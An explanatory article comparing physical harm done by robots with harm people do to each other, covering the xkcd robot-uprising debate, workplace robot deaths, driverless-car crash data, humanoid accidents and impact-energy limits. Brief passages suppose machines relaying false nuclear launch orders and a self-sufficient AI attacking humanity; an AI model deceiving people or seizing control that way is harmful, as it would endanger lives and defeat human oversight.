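# How much physical harm robots can do to people, compared with what people do to each other

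## What is the disagreement about?

Robots can injure people as other machines do, by striking, crushing or running over them, and armed robots can also shoot or bomb them. Unlike a lathe or a lorry, a robot senses its surroundings and moves under computer control, so its software partly determines what happens in an accident or an attack. Safety engineers study this danger in factories and on roads, military analysts and lawyers study it in armed drones, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether machines could one day attack people in general. In all these fields, a death count means little without a comparison, and the obvious one is with the harm that people do to each other.

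### The exchange of 2012

Two short pieces from August 2012 make that comparison in a form that is still useful. Randall Munroe, who draws the web cartoon xkcd, had recently started What If?, a site where he gives serious answers to absurd questions. A reader asked him how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. Boing Boing's *howto survive a robot uprising* (2012) shared his answer on 1 August and called him "rather sanguine".

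Munroe wrote in *Robot Apocalypse* that "robots never, ever work right" and that an uprising "would end quickly" because the machines would break down or get stuck against walls. He is a cartoonist and said he was no expert, but he drew this conclusion from his experience with robots. He had entered robotics competitions as a teenager, done an undergraduate project on robotic navigation, and worked on robots at NASA in his first job after college.

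Munroe's joke contains a serious argument. To hurt anyone, a machine has to leave the room it is in, find a person, recognise that person as a person, and keep running on whatever fuel or charge it has. Munroe found that most machines of his day would fail at one of these steps. Military drones were an exception, and he thought they would be dangerous until their fuel and missiles ran out. Nuclear weapons were a much larger exception. People have to turn the keys to launch them, but computers carry the messages that reach those people. In his scenario the computers could pass on false orders, and he thought some people would obey. The worst outcome in his essay therefore still depends on people launching the weapons.

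On 7 August, Patrick Appel discussed Munroe's piece in *Bugs In The Robot Revolution*, a post on the journalist Andrew Sullivan's blog. Appel quoted a comment that a reader had left for another writer, Alex Knapp. The commenter accepted that robots could do people only limited damage, but argued that people could do far more: "The best thing by far to cause damage to a human is another human." The commenter said machines could easily make people harm each other by no longer producing food, cutting off power and fuel, or setting everybody's bank balance to zero.

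The two sides therefore agree that a robot can do little harm with its own arms and wheels, but they disagree about whether that limit protects anybody. Munroe's conclusion, his nuclear passage aside, follows only if machines must do the harm themselves, and the commenter denied that they must. But all the commenter's examples are of machines stopping, and none is of a machine inciting one person to attack another. The commenter asserted that shortages would lead people to kill each other, but offered no evidence for this.

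### Munroe's later cartoons

Munroe returned to the subject in xkcd's *Robot Future* (2018), published on 16 March, and by then his worry had changed. The comic is a timeline that marks the present, the moment when AI can control "unstoppable swarms of killer robots", and the later moment when AI becomes self-aware and rebels. Munroe labelled the time after the rebellion as the part that lots of people seem to worry about, and the stretch before it, when the swarms exist and still obey, as the part that worries him.

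Munroe gives his reason in the drawing's hover text. explain xkcd's *1968*, a fan wiki's entry on the cartoon, quotes him as writing that "we already live in a world of flying robots killing people" and that the thing to worry about is "who the machines give power to". The fans also infer that Munroe would trust a self-aware AI more than he would trust the people who might command one. That goes beyond the drawing, which has only question marks at its far end. In the caption to xkcd's *Robots*, a slightly earlier cartoon, he made the narrower point that readers should be nervous about "the people with the resources to build them".

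This brought Munroe closer to the commenter of 2012, since both now saw people as the source of danger. But in the commenter's scenario machines are in charge and people fight each other as a result, whereas in *Robot Future* a few people are in charge and use machines against everyone else. Evidence for one scenario is therefore not evidence for the other. For example, a government that killed its opponents with drones would support only the cartoon, and riots after a long power cut would support only the comment.

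### Today's machines and future ones

Much of the disagreement over robot uprisings comes from people having different machines in mind. Munroe acknowledged that technology was constantly improving but limited his scenario to "our current machines", reprogrammed to attack blindly. His critics often answered with machines that did not exist. When Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* covered his piece, it contrasted his view with a website whose author expected robots to outrun the fastest sprinter and know every war strategy ever written down, and with a *Wired* article about drone swarms that could reproduce themselves. Those predictions and Munroe's description of the machines of 2012 could both be true.

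Descriptions of this kind can date quickly, as the example of doors shows. In 2012 Munroe described laboratory robots crashing into closed doors, and the few that got through then had to deal with rubber thresholds. By 2018 the robotics company Boston Dynamics had released a video in which a four-legged robot stops at a door and a second one, with an arm on its back, grasps the handle and holds the door open for it. According to explain xkcd's *1955*, the video drew more than four million views on its first day and many jokes about the doom of humanity. Munroe responded with *Robots*. The video shows that a robot can open a door, but not how often it failed, and Munroe's complaint had been about reliability.

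The commenter's claim also concerns the present, since farming already relies on machinery and banks already keep their accounts on computers. A claim that machines will take over in the future must also assume that they could keep working after attacking people. Munroe pointed out that machines trying to replace humanity would have to survive their own attack, and that the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion destroys electronics. They would also need repairs and electricity, so machines that killed the people who maintain them would soon stop, unless they were already a self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough robots, factories and power to maintain and multiply themselves without human labour. Claims about present machines can be tested against the record of accidents and wars, but no self-sufficient AI exists, so the case for or against one rests on argument.

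### What counts as a robot, and who is in control

For this dispute, a robot needs to be defined broadly, as a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or acts on them under computer control. Drones and driverless cars count. The commenter spoke of machines in general, which also include things that are not robots, such as a bank's computer or a simple irrigation pump. Humanoids, which have a roughly human shape and usually two arms and two legs, are prominent in films but are only one kind of robot.

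Engineers use a narrower definition. In its standard robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy", which it defines as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, "without human intervention". ISO therefore classes a mechanical arm that a person operates remotely as a "robotic device", not a robot. In a draft of the next edition, which is out to members for comment, ISO (2025) keeps both definitions and notes that a mobile robot may have a means of remote control as well as autonomous operation.

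The definition of a robot affects the count. Many drones have a pilot who steers by camera and an onboard computer that keeps the aircraft level, and one could argue from ISO's wording that such a drone is a robot or that it is only a device. If it is a device, the comparison excludes everyone it kills. It is safer to count the drone as a robot and record separately how much of its behaviour a person controlled.

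A robot is remotely operated when a person at a distance steers it and sees through its cameras. It is autonomous when it carries out a stated function without a person deciding at that moment. The function has to be stated because the same machine can be autonomous in one function and remotely operated in another. For example, a drone might hold its course by itself while a pilot picks the target. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human decision once somebody has switched it on.

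### Three kinds of harm

Suppose a pharmacy delivers medicine in a driverless van. One evening the van's software mistakes a pedestrian in a dark coat for a shadow, and the van runs her over. This is direct harm, because the machine's own action caused the injury and no person chose the victim. The term covers accidents like this one, and it would also cover the attacks in Munroe's scenario if a van ever drove at people because its own software had selected them.

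If a man breaks into the van's remote controls and steers it at his neighbour, this is enabled harm, which people inflict using a machine, though the injuries may be the same as before. Enabled harm also includes violence that people commit because a machine informed, persuaded or deceived them. If the van's camera system wrongly reported a visitor as an armed burglar and the householder shot him, the death would be enabled harm even though the van touched no one. A nuclear launch by officers who believed a false order on a screen would also count.

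In the third case, a faulty update keeps the whole fleet of vans in its garage for a week, and a patient who depends on insulin runs out and dies. This is harm by withdrawal, the injury or death that follows when machines that people rely on for food, power, money or medicine stop working. It can happen without any attack by a machine or a person. If desperate customers then fought over the pharmacy's last boxes of insulin, their injuries would still count as harm by withdrawal, because the stoppage set off the fight. All the commenter's examples are of this kind.

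Autonomous weapons are hard to classify as causing either direct or enabled harm. A commander who releases one into an area has decided that someone there should die, but the machine selects the victim. The machine's selection suggests direct harm, while the commander's use of it to kill suggests enabled harm. Anyone who includes these weapons in a total has to state which way they counted them.

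### Who or what caused a death

Even after separating the kinds of harm, people can disagree about whether a robot or a person caused a death. When a remotely operated drone kills a soldier, the machine carries the explosive to him, a pilot aims it, an officer orders the attack, and a manufacturer has built the drone for that purpose. People who count deaths by what struck the body will attribute this one to a robot, while those who count by who chose the victim will attribute it to a person. In a war with many drones, Munroe's low opinion of robots will look badly mistaken by the first count but will be unaffected by the second.

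But if we count harm by what struck the body, we also have to attribute most murders to knives and guns, and hold people responsible only for what they do with their bare hands. To compare robots with people, it makes more sense to ask who or what chose the victim, as the definition of direct harm does. This approach tends to leave out designers and manufacturers, and a crash in Florida shows how much else it can leave out.

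On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving through Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), McGee was looking on the floor for his dropped phone when he ran a stop sign at 65 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and severely injured her boyfriend. McGee's distraction was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it, but an event can have several such causes. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and checked better that drivers were paying attention. IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash* reports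 that their lawyers recovered data showing that the car had identified the hazard seconds before impact but had not triggered emergency braking.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, which had argued that McGee was entirely to blame. *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* (The Independent) reports that the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, and *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) describes the company's appeal. A statistician could defensibly count this death as one killing by a robot, as none, or as a third of one.

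Court records do not settle the matter either, because what a court awards depends on who died. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most American states a driver who was two-thirds to blame would collect nothing. The carmaker would not have to pay for such a death, even if the car's design contributed as much as it did in a crash that killed someone else.

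Early reports can be wrong about whether a robot or a person caused a death. When a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila, the driver told investigators that the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software had been engaged, and her family blamed the software. Tesla said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the National Transportation Safety Board also found that the driver had done this, overriding the system.

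## How many people have robots killed in civilian life?

The longest record of deaths involving robots comes from American factories, which began to use industrial robots in the early 1960s. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, dates the first death to 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker. The arm kept operating, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes.

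Five years later, a robot killed a worker in Michigan. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), a bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control, describes this death in much more detail. The robot took metal castings out of a machine, dipped them in a cooling tank and placed them in a press, repeating this cycle of 27 programmed steps about once a minute. On 21 July 1984 its 34-year-old operator got past the safety rail while the robot was running, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole meant to limit the arm's movement. The robot then stalled and kept pressing on his chest. His heart and breathing stopped, and he died in hospital five days later. He had 15 years' experience of die casting and had finished a one-week robotics course about a month before the accident.

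The CDC called this the first documented robot-related death in the United States, so its investigators had evidently not heard of the one in 1979. They did know of two cases in Japan in which workers suffered extensive crush injuries. Even specialists had trouble from the start finding out how many people robots had killed.

### Deaths in American workplaces

Layne made the most careful American count of work deaths involving robots, for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. He used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states compile from death certificates, medical examiners' reports and news stories. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless", "exoskeleton" and "cobot" (a robot designed to work alongside people). He then read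 the matches and kept only those in which a robot had played a part. He found 41 deaths in the 26 years from 1992 to 2017, or fewer than two a year, compared with thousands of homicides a year in the United States.

Layne used a broad rule for including cases, so not all 41 deaths were direct harm. A worker who fell from a height while repairing a robot would count, even if the robot never moved. In 32 cases (78%), the description showed that the robot had made contact with the victim while moving under its own power, which fits the definition of direct harm well. The census's injury codes suggest that crushing was more common than a blow, although Layne summarises these 32 cases as robots striking people. Under those codes, 25 of the 41 deaths were people caught in running machinery and five were people struck by an object.

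In 34 of the 41 deaths (83%), the robot was stationary. The victims came to these robots, often to repair them, so the robots did not face the obstacle that Munroe had argued would stop a hostile machine, which was having to leave its room and find somebody. At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the type of maintenance in 17 of these, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Layne's main advice for traditional robots is to keep people out of the fenced area and to cut and lock off the power before anyone goes in for such work. The number of deaths is therefore low partly because fences and switches keep people and robots apart, and it does not show that the robots are too weak to kill.

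The deaths were also spread evenly over time, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Over roughly the same period, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. These figures don't show that each robot became much safer, because the installations are worldwide and the deaths are American. Jeff Burnstein, president of the industry's trade association, told Business Insurance that there had been very few deaths or major accidents, and he partly credited employers who followed voluntary safety standards. He was speaking for the companies that sell the robots, but Layne's figures are consistent with what he said.

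### Why an earlier count was higher

When NIOSH opened a research centre on robots at work in 2017, it reported 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's count covers two more years but is 20 lower. ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017) reports that the figure of 61 came from the same census that Layne used.

Layne does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that he checked each match by hand. He excluded accidents that had nothing to do with a robot, where the description mentioned one only because tending it was part of the worker's regular job. A researcher who relied more on the keywords would have kept these cases. This explanation is an inference, and NIOSH may also have defined a robot more broadly in 2017.

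Layne thought his figure was probably too low. He had not searched for terms such as "manipulator" or "autonomous mobile robot", and some descriptions, especially older ones, were too short to show whether a robot was present. For those years, 41 is a reasonable minimum, but the true number could be higher than 61.

Deaths have continued since 2017. *Accident Search Results* from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, include 20 cases for the word "robot" between January 2019 and February 2024, nine of them fatal. One of the nine workers died of natural causes. Of the other eight cases, three have titles that name a robot as the machine that crushed or caught somebody: a robot arm, a spot-welding robot and a robotic palletiser, which stacks goods for shipping. The remaining five titles do not make clear what part a robot played. In one,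 an employee died while lubricating the rollers of a machine. Eight deaths in about five years would be close to Layne's rate, but nobody has checked this list as he checked his.

### Injuries at work

Robots injure many more workers than they kill. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of these, with 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The researchers concluded that guards and sensors need to detect a single hand or foot, not only a whole person.

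The best source on less severe injuries is *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which found 1,076 robot-related claims over 20 years. About 85% were for injuries that needed only medical treatment or no more than a week off work. Six were for injuries that left workers permanently unable to do any job, and one led to death benefits.

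Only some of these 1,076 claims were for collisions with a robot. About a fifth were for strains and similar injuries, which workers suffered while lifting parts or doing repetitive work at a robot, and a tenth were for falls, slips and trips. Suresh and colleagues could confirm in only about half the cases that the robot was on. The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the two decades, which they attribute to new safety standards and better technology. They may be right, but they did not adjust for the number of workers or robots, so a shrinking factory workforce could also have contributed.

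Accidents may change as more robots work outside safety cages. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a death in 2015 at a water-bottling company in Washington State that used driverless forklifts. One forklift stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an obstacle, probably a torn piece of plastic caught on its forks. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull the plastic out, without first pressing the emergency stop. He was outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted as designed, and the forks came down on him.

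The same investigators report two serious injuries from demolition robots, which a worker controls from nearby. One operator, who wore the controller at his waist, knocked it against the machine while moving a cable, and the machine pinned him to a wall. An injury count using ISO's narrower definition of a robot would probably leave him out, although the machine crushed him much as the factory robots crushed their victims.

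### Driverless cars

The best-known death involving a driverless car happened in March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car running the company's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, who was there to take over if the system failed, was not watching the road. The software was steering, so this was direct harm, even though an attentive driver might have prevented it.

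The fullest current figures on driverless passenger cars come from Waymo, one of the companies that run them, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer such crashes, a difference of 55. This implies that they had about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. For crashes that caused any injury, the rates were 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Waymo included crashes regardless of who was at fault and counted injuries to people both inside and outside its cars.

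Waymo counted its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For the human drivers, it used police records and mileage estimates from the same counties. It left out motorways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

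This is still a company's assessment of its own product, and the comparison has weaknesses. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. The cities get hardly any snow. Waymo also confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists the severity as unknown if it cannot get a report in time, so its count could miss some serious crashes. Even if the true number were double, the rate would be about a tenth of the human one. Underreporting also makes the human drivers look safer than they are. NHTSA estimates that about a third of their injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo corrected for this in its figures for all injuries but not in those for serious ones.

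Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because, it says, its cars have not yet driven far enough for a difference in deaths to be statistically significant. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing a serious injury or a death over this distance. Only some of those would have been fatal, and chance has a large effect on such small numbers. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulations are weaker evidence than real driving.

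News reports of deaths and injuries "involving" driverless cars also need careful reading, because another car may have hit the person first. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) covers a death in Dallas in August in which, police said, another car hit the man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) gives Waymo's account of a July crash in Los Angeles, in which a car struck a pedestrian, swerved across the road and hit the Waymo. A cyclist was seriously injured in Miami Beach the same month. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report that a car making a U-turn hit the cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. Although a Waymo was present each time, a tally that listed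 all three cases under driverless cars would be misleading about which vehicle began the harm. However, the Los Angeles and Miami Beach accounts come from Waymo, which has an interest in blaming the other driver.

In another crash, on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school. HotNews.ro's *Waymo, divizia de mașini autonome a Google, anchetată în urma unui accident*, a Romanian article based on Reuters, reports Waymo's statement that its car braked from 27 kilometres an hour to below 10 before the impact, and its estimate that a fully attentive person would have hit the child at about 22. That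 estimate comes from Waymo's own model and assumes that the person would have approached at the same speed, but a careful driver might already have slowed down on seeing a crowd of children.

### Surgical robots

Deaths in surgery are much harder to blame on a machine, because a surgeon usually controls the robot's instruments from a console. If an instrument cuts an artery and the patient bleeds to death, the instrument may have moved wrongly or the surgeon may have misdirected it. The patient might also have died if the surgeon had used hand-held tools, particularly if the patient was already very ill. An investigator would have to examine the machine's records and the patient's history, and might still be unsure.

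Workplace statistics do not show how many patients surgical robots have killed. Layne points out that the federal injury codes put surgical robots in the same category as X-ray machines and many other kinds of medical equipment. The census he uses also leaves out patients, because it covers only people who die from injuries at work.

### Humanoids

In June 2026 a video spread online of a humanoid robot spinning round and kicking a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The robot, a Unitree G1 weighing about 32 kilograms, was performing martial-arts moves in front of a crowd. The boy doubled over and fell to the ground. NDTV, quoting the newspaper Shanghai Daily, reported that he had escaped serious injury and that his mother had complained about how slowly the staff reacted.

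Accounts differ on whether the robot was remotely operated. The parents said that staff were operating it and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), published by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. In NDTV's article, the only suggestion that it was autonomous comes from a social-media user, who asked readers to assume so in order to pose a question about liability. A subheading in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) says that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended", but the article names no engineer and gives no source for the remark. Newsbomb's *Κίνα*, a Greek report, says that the cause of the kick remained unclear. The parents' version is the most specific, but they were in a dispute with the staff and had a reason to hold them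 responsible.

Both descriptions could be partly true. A staff member might have pressed a button to start a stored routine, and the robot might then have kept its balance and kicked without further instructions. Nobody would have aimed the kick at the boy, and RT en Español itself calls it accidental. The kick would then be direct harm and would resemble the death in Michigan, where a man stood within reach of a machine that repeated a programmed movement regardless of his presence. But visitors to a show have had no safety training, and no fence kept the boy out of reach.

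NDTV describes a school sports day in Xinjiang in May at which a robot fell over and started kicking while the performers around it backed away. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports an apparent malfunction in September, in which a robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand. Neither account mentions an injury. But viral videos are a poor measure of how dangerous humanoids are, because they show the most striking accidents and don't show how many hours the machines ran without one.

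### What the counts leave out

Many of these uncertainties come from the way officials record injuries. Schoonover and colleagues noted in 2019 that injuries caused by robots had no standard code, and that the data systems did not describe in detail how such accidents happened. Researchers therefore have to search for words, and the results depend on which words a clerk used. Layne reports that by 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots, which would make much of this searching unnecessary.

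Two careful searches can also produce very different results for the same place. Layne found six deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, whereas Suresh and colleagues found only one claim with death benefits there between 2001 and 2020. The periods overlap only in part, and the state insurer whose records Suresh and colleagues used covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Some employers insure themselves, and companies with more than 100 employees, where most of the deaths in Layne's study happened, may be more likely to do so.

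There is even less data from outside the United States. Suresh and colleagues list only seven studies of robot-related deaths and injuries since 1987, from the United States, Germany, Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Finland. None are from China, which installs more industrial robots than any other country. Workplace studies also exclude people who are not at work, such as patients, pedestrians and children at shows, so nobody can give a reliable worldwide total for civilian deaths. The American figures show that robots killed few workers in a country that kept most of its robots behind fences, and they may not apply to countries with weaker safety rules.

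Almost none of these records include near misses, although near misses can reveal a danger before anyone dies. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times in one school year, according to HotNews.ro. Waymo said that none of these incidents ended in a collision, so they don't count toward its injury rates. They became known because the school district reported them, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software. Factories seldom have such an outside observer. The Michigan operator's colleagues had occasionally seen him inside the safety rail while the robot was running and had warned him, but NIOSH learned of those earlier entries only when it investigated his death.

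## What makes a robot physically dangerous to a person?

A robot can hit a person, crush them against something solid, fall on them, or injure them with the tool or load in its gripper. Crushing seems to have caused most of the factory deaths, but humanoids cause a wider mix of accidents. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids by type. The robot fell onto somebody in 18 of them, struck somebody with an arm or its torso in 15, crushed or pinched somebody while handing over an object in 12, and dropped an object or tool in 11. A swinging leg, as in the Xinjiang kick, accounted for 10. These counts don't give an accident rate per hour of work, and some of the other categories, such as errors of perception, are causes rather than types of contact.

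### Free impacts and crushing

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so halving the speed removes three-quarters of the energy. Based on Waymo's figures, braking had removed at least 86% of its car's kinetic energy by the time the car hit the child in Santa Monica.

Only part of a robot's kinetic energy goes into the body it hits. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain the model that engineers use to work out how much. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the flesh. The spring shortens until both masses are moving at the same speed, and at that moment it holds this much energy:

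E = ½ × (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H) × v²

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, m_R is the robot's effective mass (the mass that takes part in the collision), and m_H is the effective mass of the body part. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives ISO's simple rule for m_R, which is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the full mass of its load. ISO's value for m_H is 0.6 kg for a hand and 40 kg for a chest.

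Suppose a robot arm has 20 kg of moving parts, holds a 2 kg load and moves at half a metre a second. Its effective mass is 12 kg and its kinetic energy is 1.5 joules. If it hits a hand in mid-air, the hand bounces away and the flesh absorbs only about 0.07 joules. If the hand is resting on a steel table, it can't move away, so it absorbs all 1.5 joules, about 21 times as much. The motor may also keep pushing after the arm has stopped moving, as it did in Michigan.

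We can judge whether 1.5 joules is a lot by comparing it with the usual limits, which come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work in contact with people. Zanella and colleagues trace these limits mainly to a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. ISO allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second as for longer ones, because flesh tolerates brief loads better.

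A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores F²/(2k) of energy, so each force limit implies an energy limit. The table uses the forces and stiffnesses that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce from ISO.

| Body region | Force limit, sustained contact (newtons) | Energy at that force (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 0.03 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 0.06 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 0.13 |
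| Chest | 140 | 0.39 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 0.48 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 0.61 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 0.65 |

Doubling the force quadruples the energy, so the limit for a hand in a brief contact is about 0.52 joules. The hand in mid-air absorbs well under that limit, while the hand on the table absorbs almost three times the limit.

Engineers turn the same limits into a maximum speed. For a brief contact, the arm in the example could move at up to 1.35 metres a second near a free hand, but only 0.30 near a hand on a table. If pinching the hand against the table counts as sustained contact, the 0.30 falls to 0.15. It isn't always clear whether a contact is brief or sustained. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a study of the specification's wording, points out that ISO distinguishes the two in one place by whether the body part can recoil, and elsewhere by how long the contact lasts. If a robot pinches a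 hand and pulls back at once, the contact is sustained under the first definition and brief under the second.

### Falls

A falling robot gets its energy from its own weight. The energy equals its mass times gravitational acceleration (9.81 metres per second squared) times the height its centre of mass drops. A 32 kg humanoid like the one in Xinjiang releases about 200 joules if its centre of mass drops 0.65 metres. A 91 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases about 800 joules. A 7 kg bowling ball would have to fall about 3 metres to release as much energy as the smaller robot, and almost 12 metres to match the larger one.

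These figures are upper bounds on the gravitational energy a falling robot can transfer to a bystander. The floor usually absorbs much of the energy, the robot's joints and casing absorb some, and a person who is knocked aside absorbs less than one who is pinned down. But the highest energy limit in the table is 0.65 joules, or 2.6 joules for a brief contact. A person who absorbed just 2% of the energy from the smaller robot's fall would exceed every limit in the table.

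However, these are limits for pain, not for serious injuries such as a broken skull. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) describes energy thresholds for injury as scarce, particularly for sharp or pointed objects. So the comparison shows that a falling humanoid is far outside what ISO would accept in a factory, but not how likely it is to kill someone. An 80 kg man who falls over also releases about 700 joules, and rugby players often fall on each other, mostly without serious injury. But a human body is soft and people usually try to break their fall, while a metal robot may land on somebody with the edge of a rigid limb.

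### Tools and loads

A robot that is safe with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a screwdriver, because pressure is force divided by area. If an arm pushes with 140 newtons through a pad of 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 14 newtons per square centimetre. Through a tip of 0.1 square centimetres, it is 1,400. ISO therefore sets limits for pressure as well as force. The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad contacts, such as with the arm.

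Blades and rough edges can also drag across the skin. Existing energy limits did not cover such shearing contacts, so *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* tested them on pig tissue as a stand-in for human hands and fingers. The results are a first estimate, and pig tissue may not tear exactly as a human finger does.

A simpler danger is that a robot drops a heavy load. Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, can lift 22.7 kg. If it dropped that load from 1.5 metres, the load would land with about 330 joules of energy, more than the smaller humanoid's whole body would in a fall.

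### Brooks's three-metre rule

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks gives the best-known warning about falls, advising people to stay at least three metres from any full-size robot that is walking on two legs. Brooks began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later founded a company that sold thousands of robots to factories.

His argument starts from how these robots balance. Human tendons act as springs, storing energy from one step and returning it in the next. Today's humanoids are stiff, and when they start to tip, powerful motors pump energy into their legs to keep them upright. If the robot recovers, its legs release that energy against the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls anyway, its legs may swing through the air at high speed and hit whoever is there. The 200 and 800 joules above are therefore upper bounds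 only for a robot that falls passively, without its motors adding energy.

One reader asked Brooks why the robot could not cut power to its motors once it sensed it was falling. He answered that the limbs would already be moving and keep their kinetic energy, "like an axe falling on you".

Brooks then warns that people shouldn't trust full-size robots just because small ones seem safe. If every length in a robot doubles, its volume and mass grow eightfold, and he concludes that it needs eight times as much energy. He reasons from force equals mass times acceleration, which gives eight times the *force*, but this underestimates the energy of a fall. That energy also depends on the height of the drop, which doubles too, so it grows with the fourth power of the robot's height, or 16 times. For a robot half as big again, the factor is about 5.1, where Brooks has 3.4. (Energy would grow with the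 cube of height for limbs that swing at the same speed in both robots.) Brooks does add that the true figure could be above eight, but his reason is that large robots need disproportionately thick legs.

The two humanoids in the worked example fit the corrected rule quite well. The larger one's centre of mass drops 1.38 times as far, so the rule predicts 3.7 times the energy, and the actual ratio is 3.9. But even the smaller one's fall involves 200 joules, which suggests that small humanoids call for more caution than Brooks's "safe-ish" implies, especially around children.

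Three metres is a rule of thumb, and Brooks does not derive it. It seems reasonable for a robot about 1.8 metres tall, which could reach somewhat further than its own height with an outstretched arm and might stumble a step or two before it fell. He also speaks from experience, having stood much too close to an earlier Digit when it fell. However, his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

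### How makers have responded

The simplest way to reduce the risk of a robot falling on someone is to replace its legs with wheels. Brooks considers wheeled robots inherently safer because a legged one can fall on somebody if it loses power, and he expects most machines called humanoids to have wheels eventually. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. But wheels are little use on stairs, and most makers want their robots to go wherever people go.

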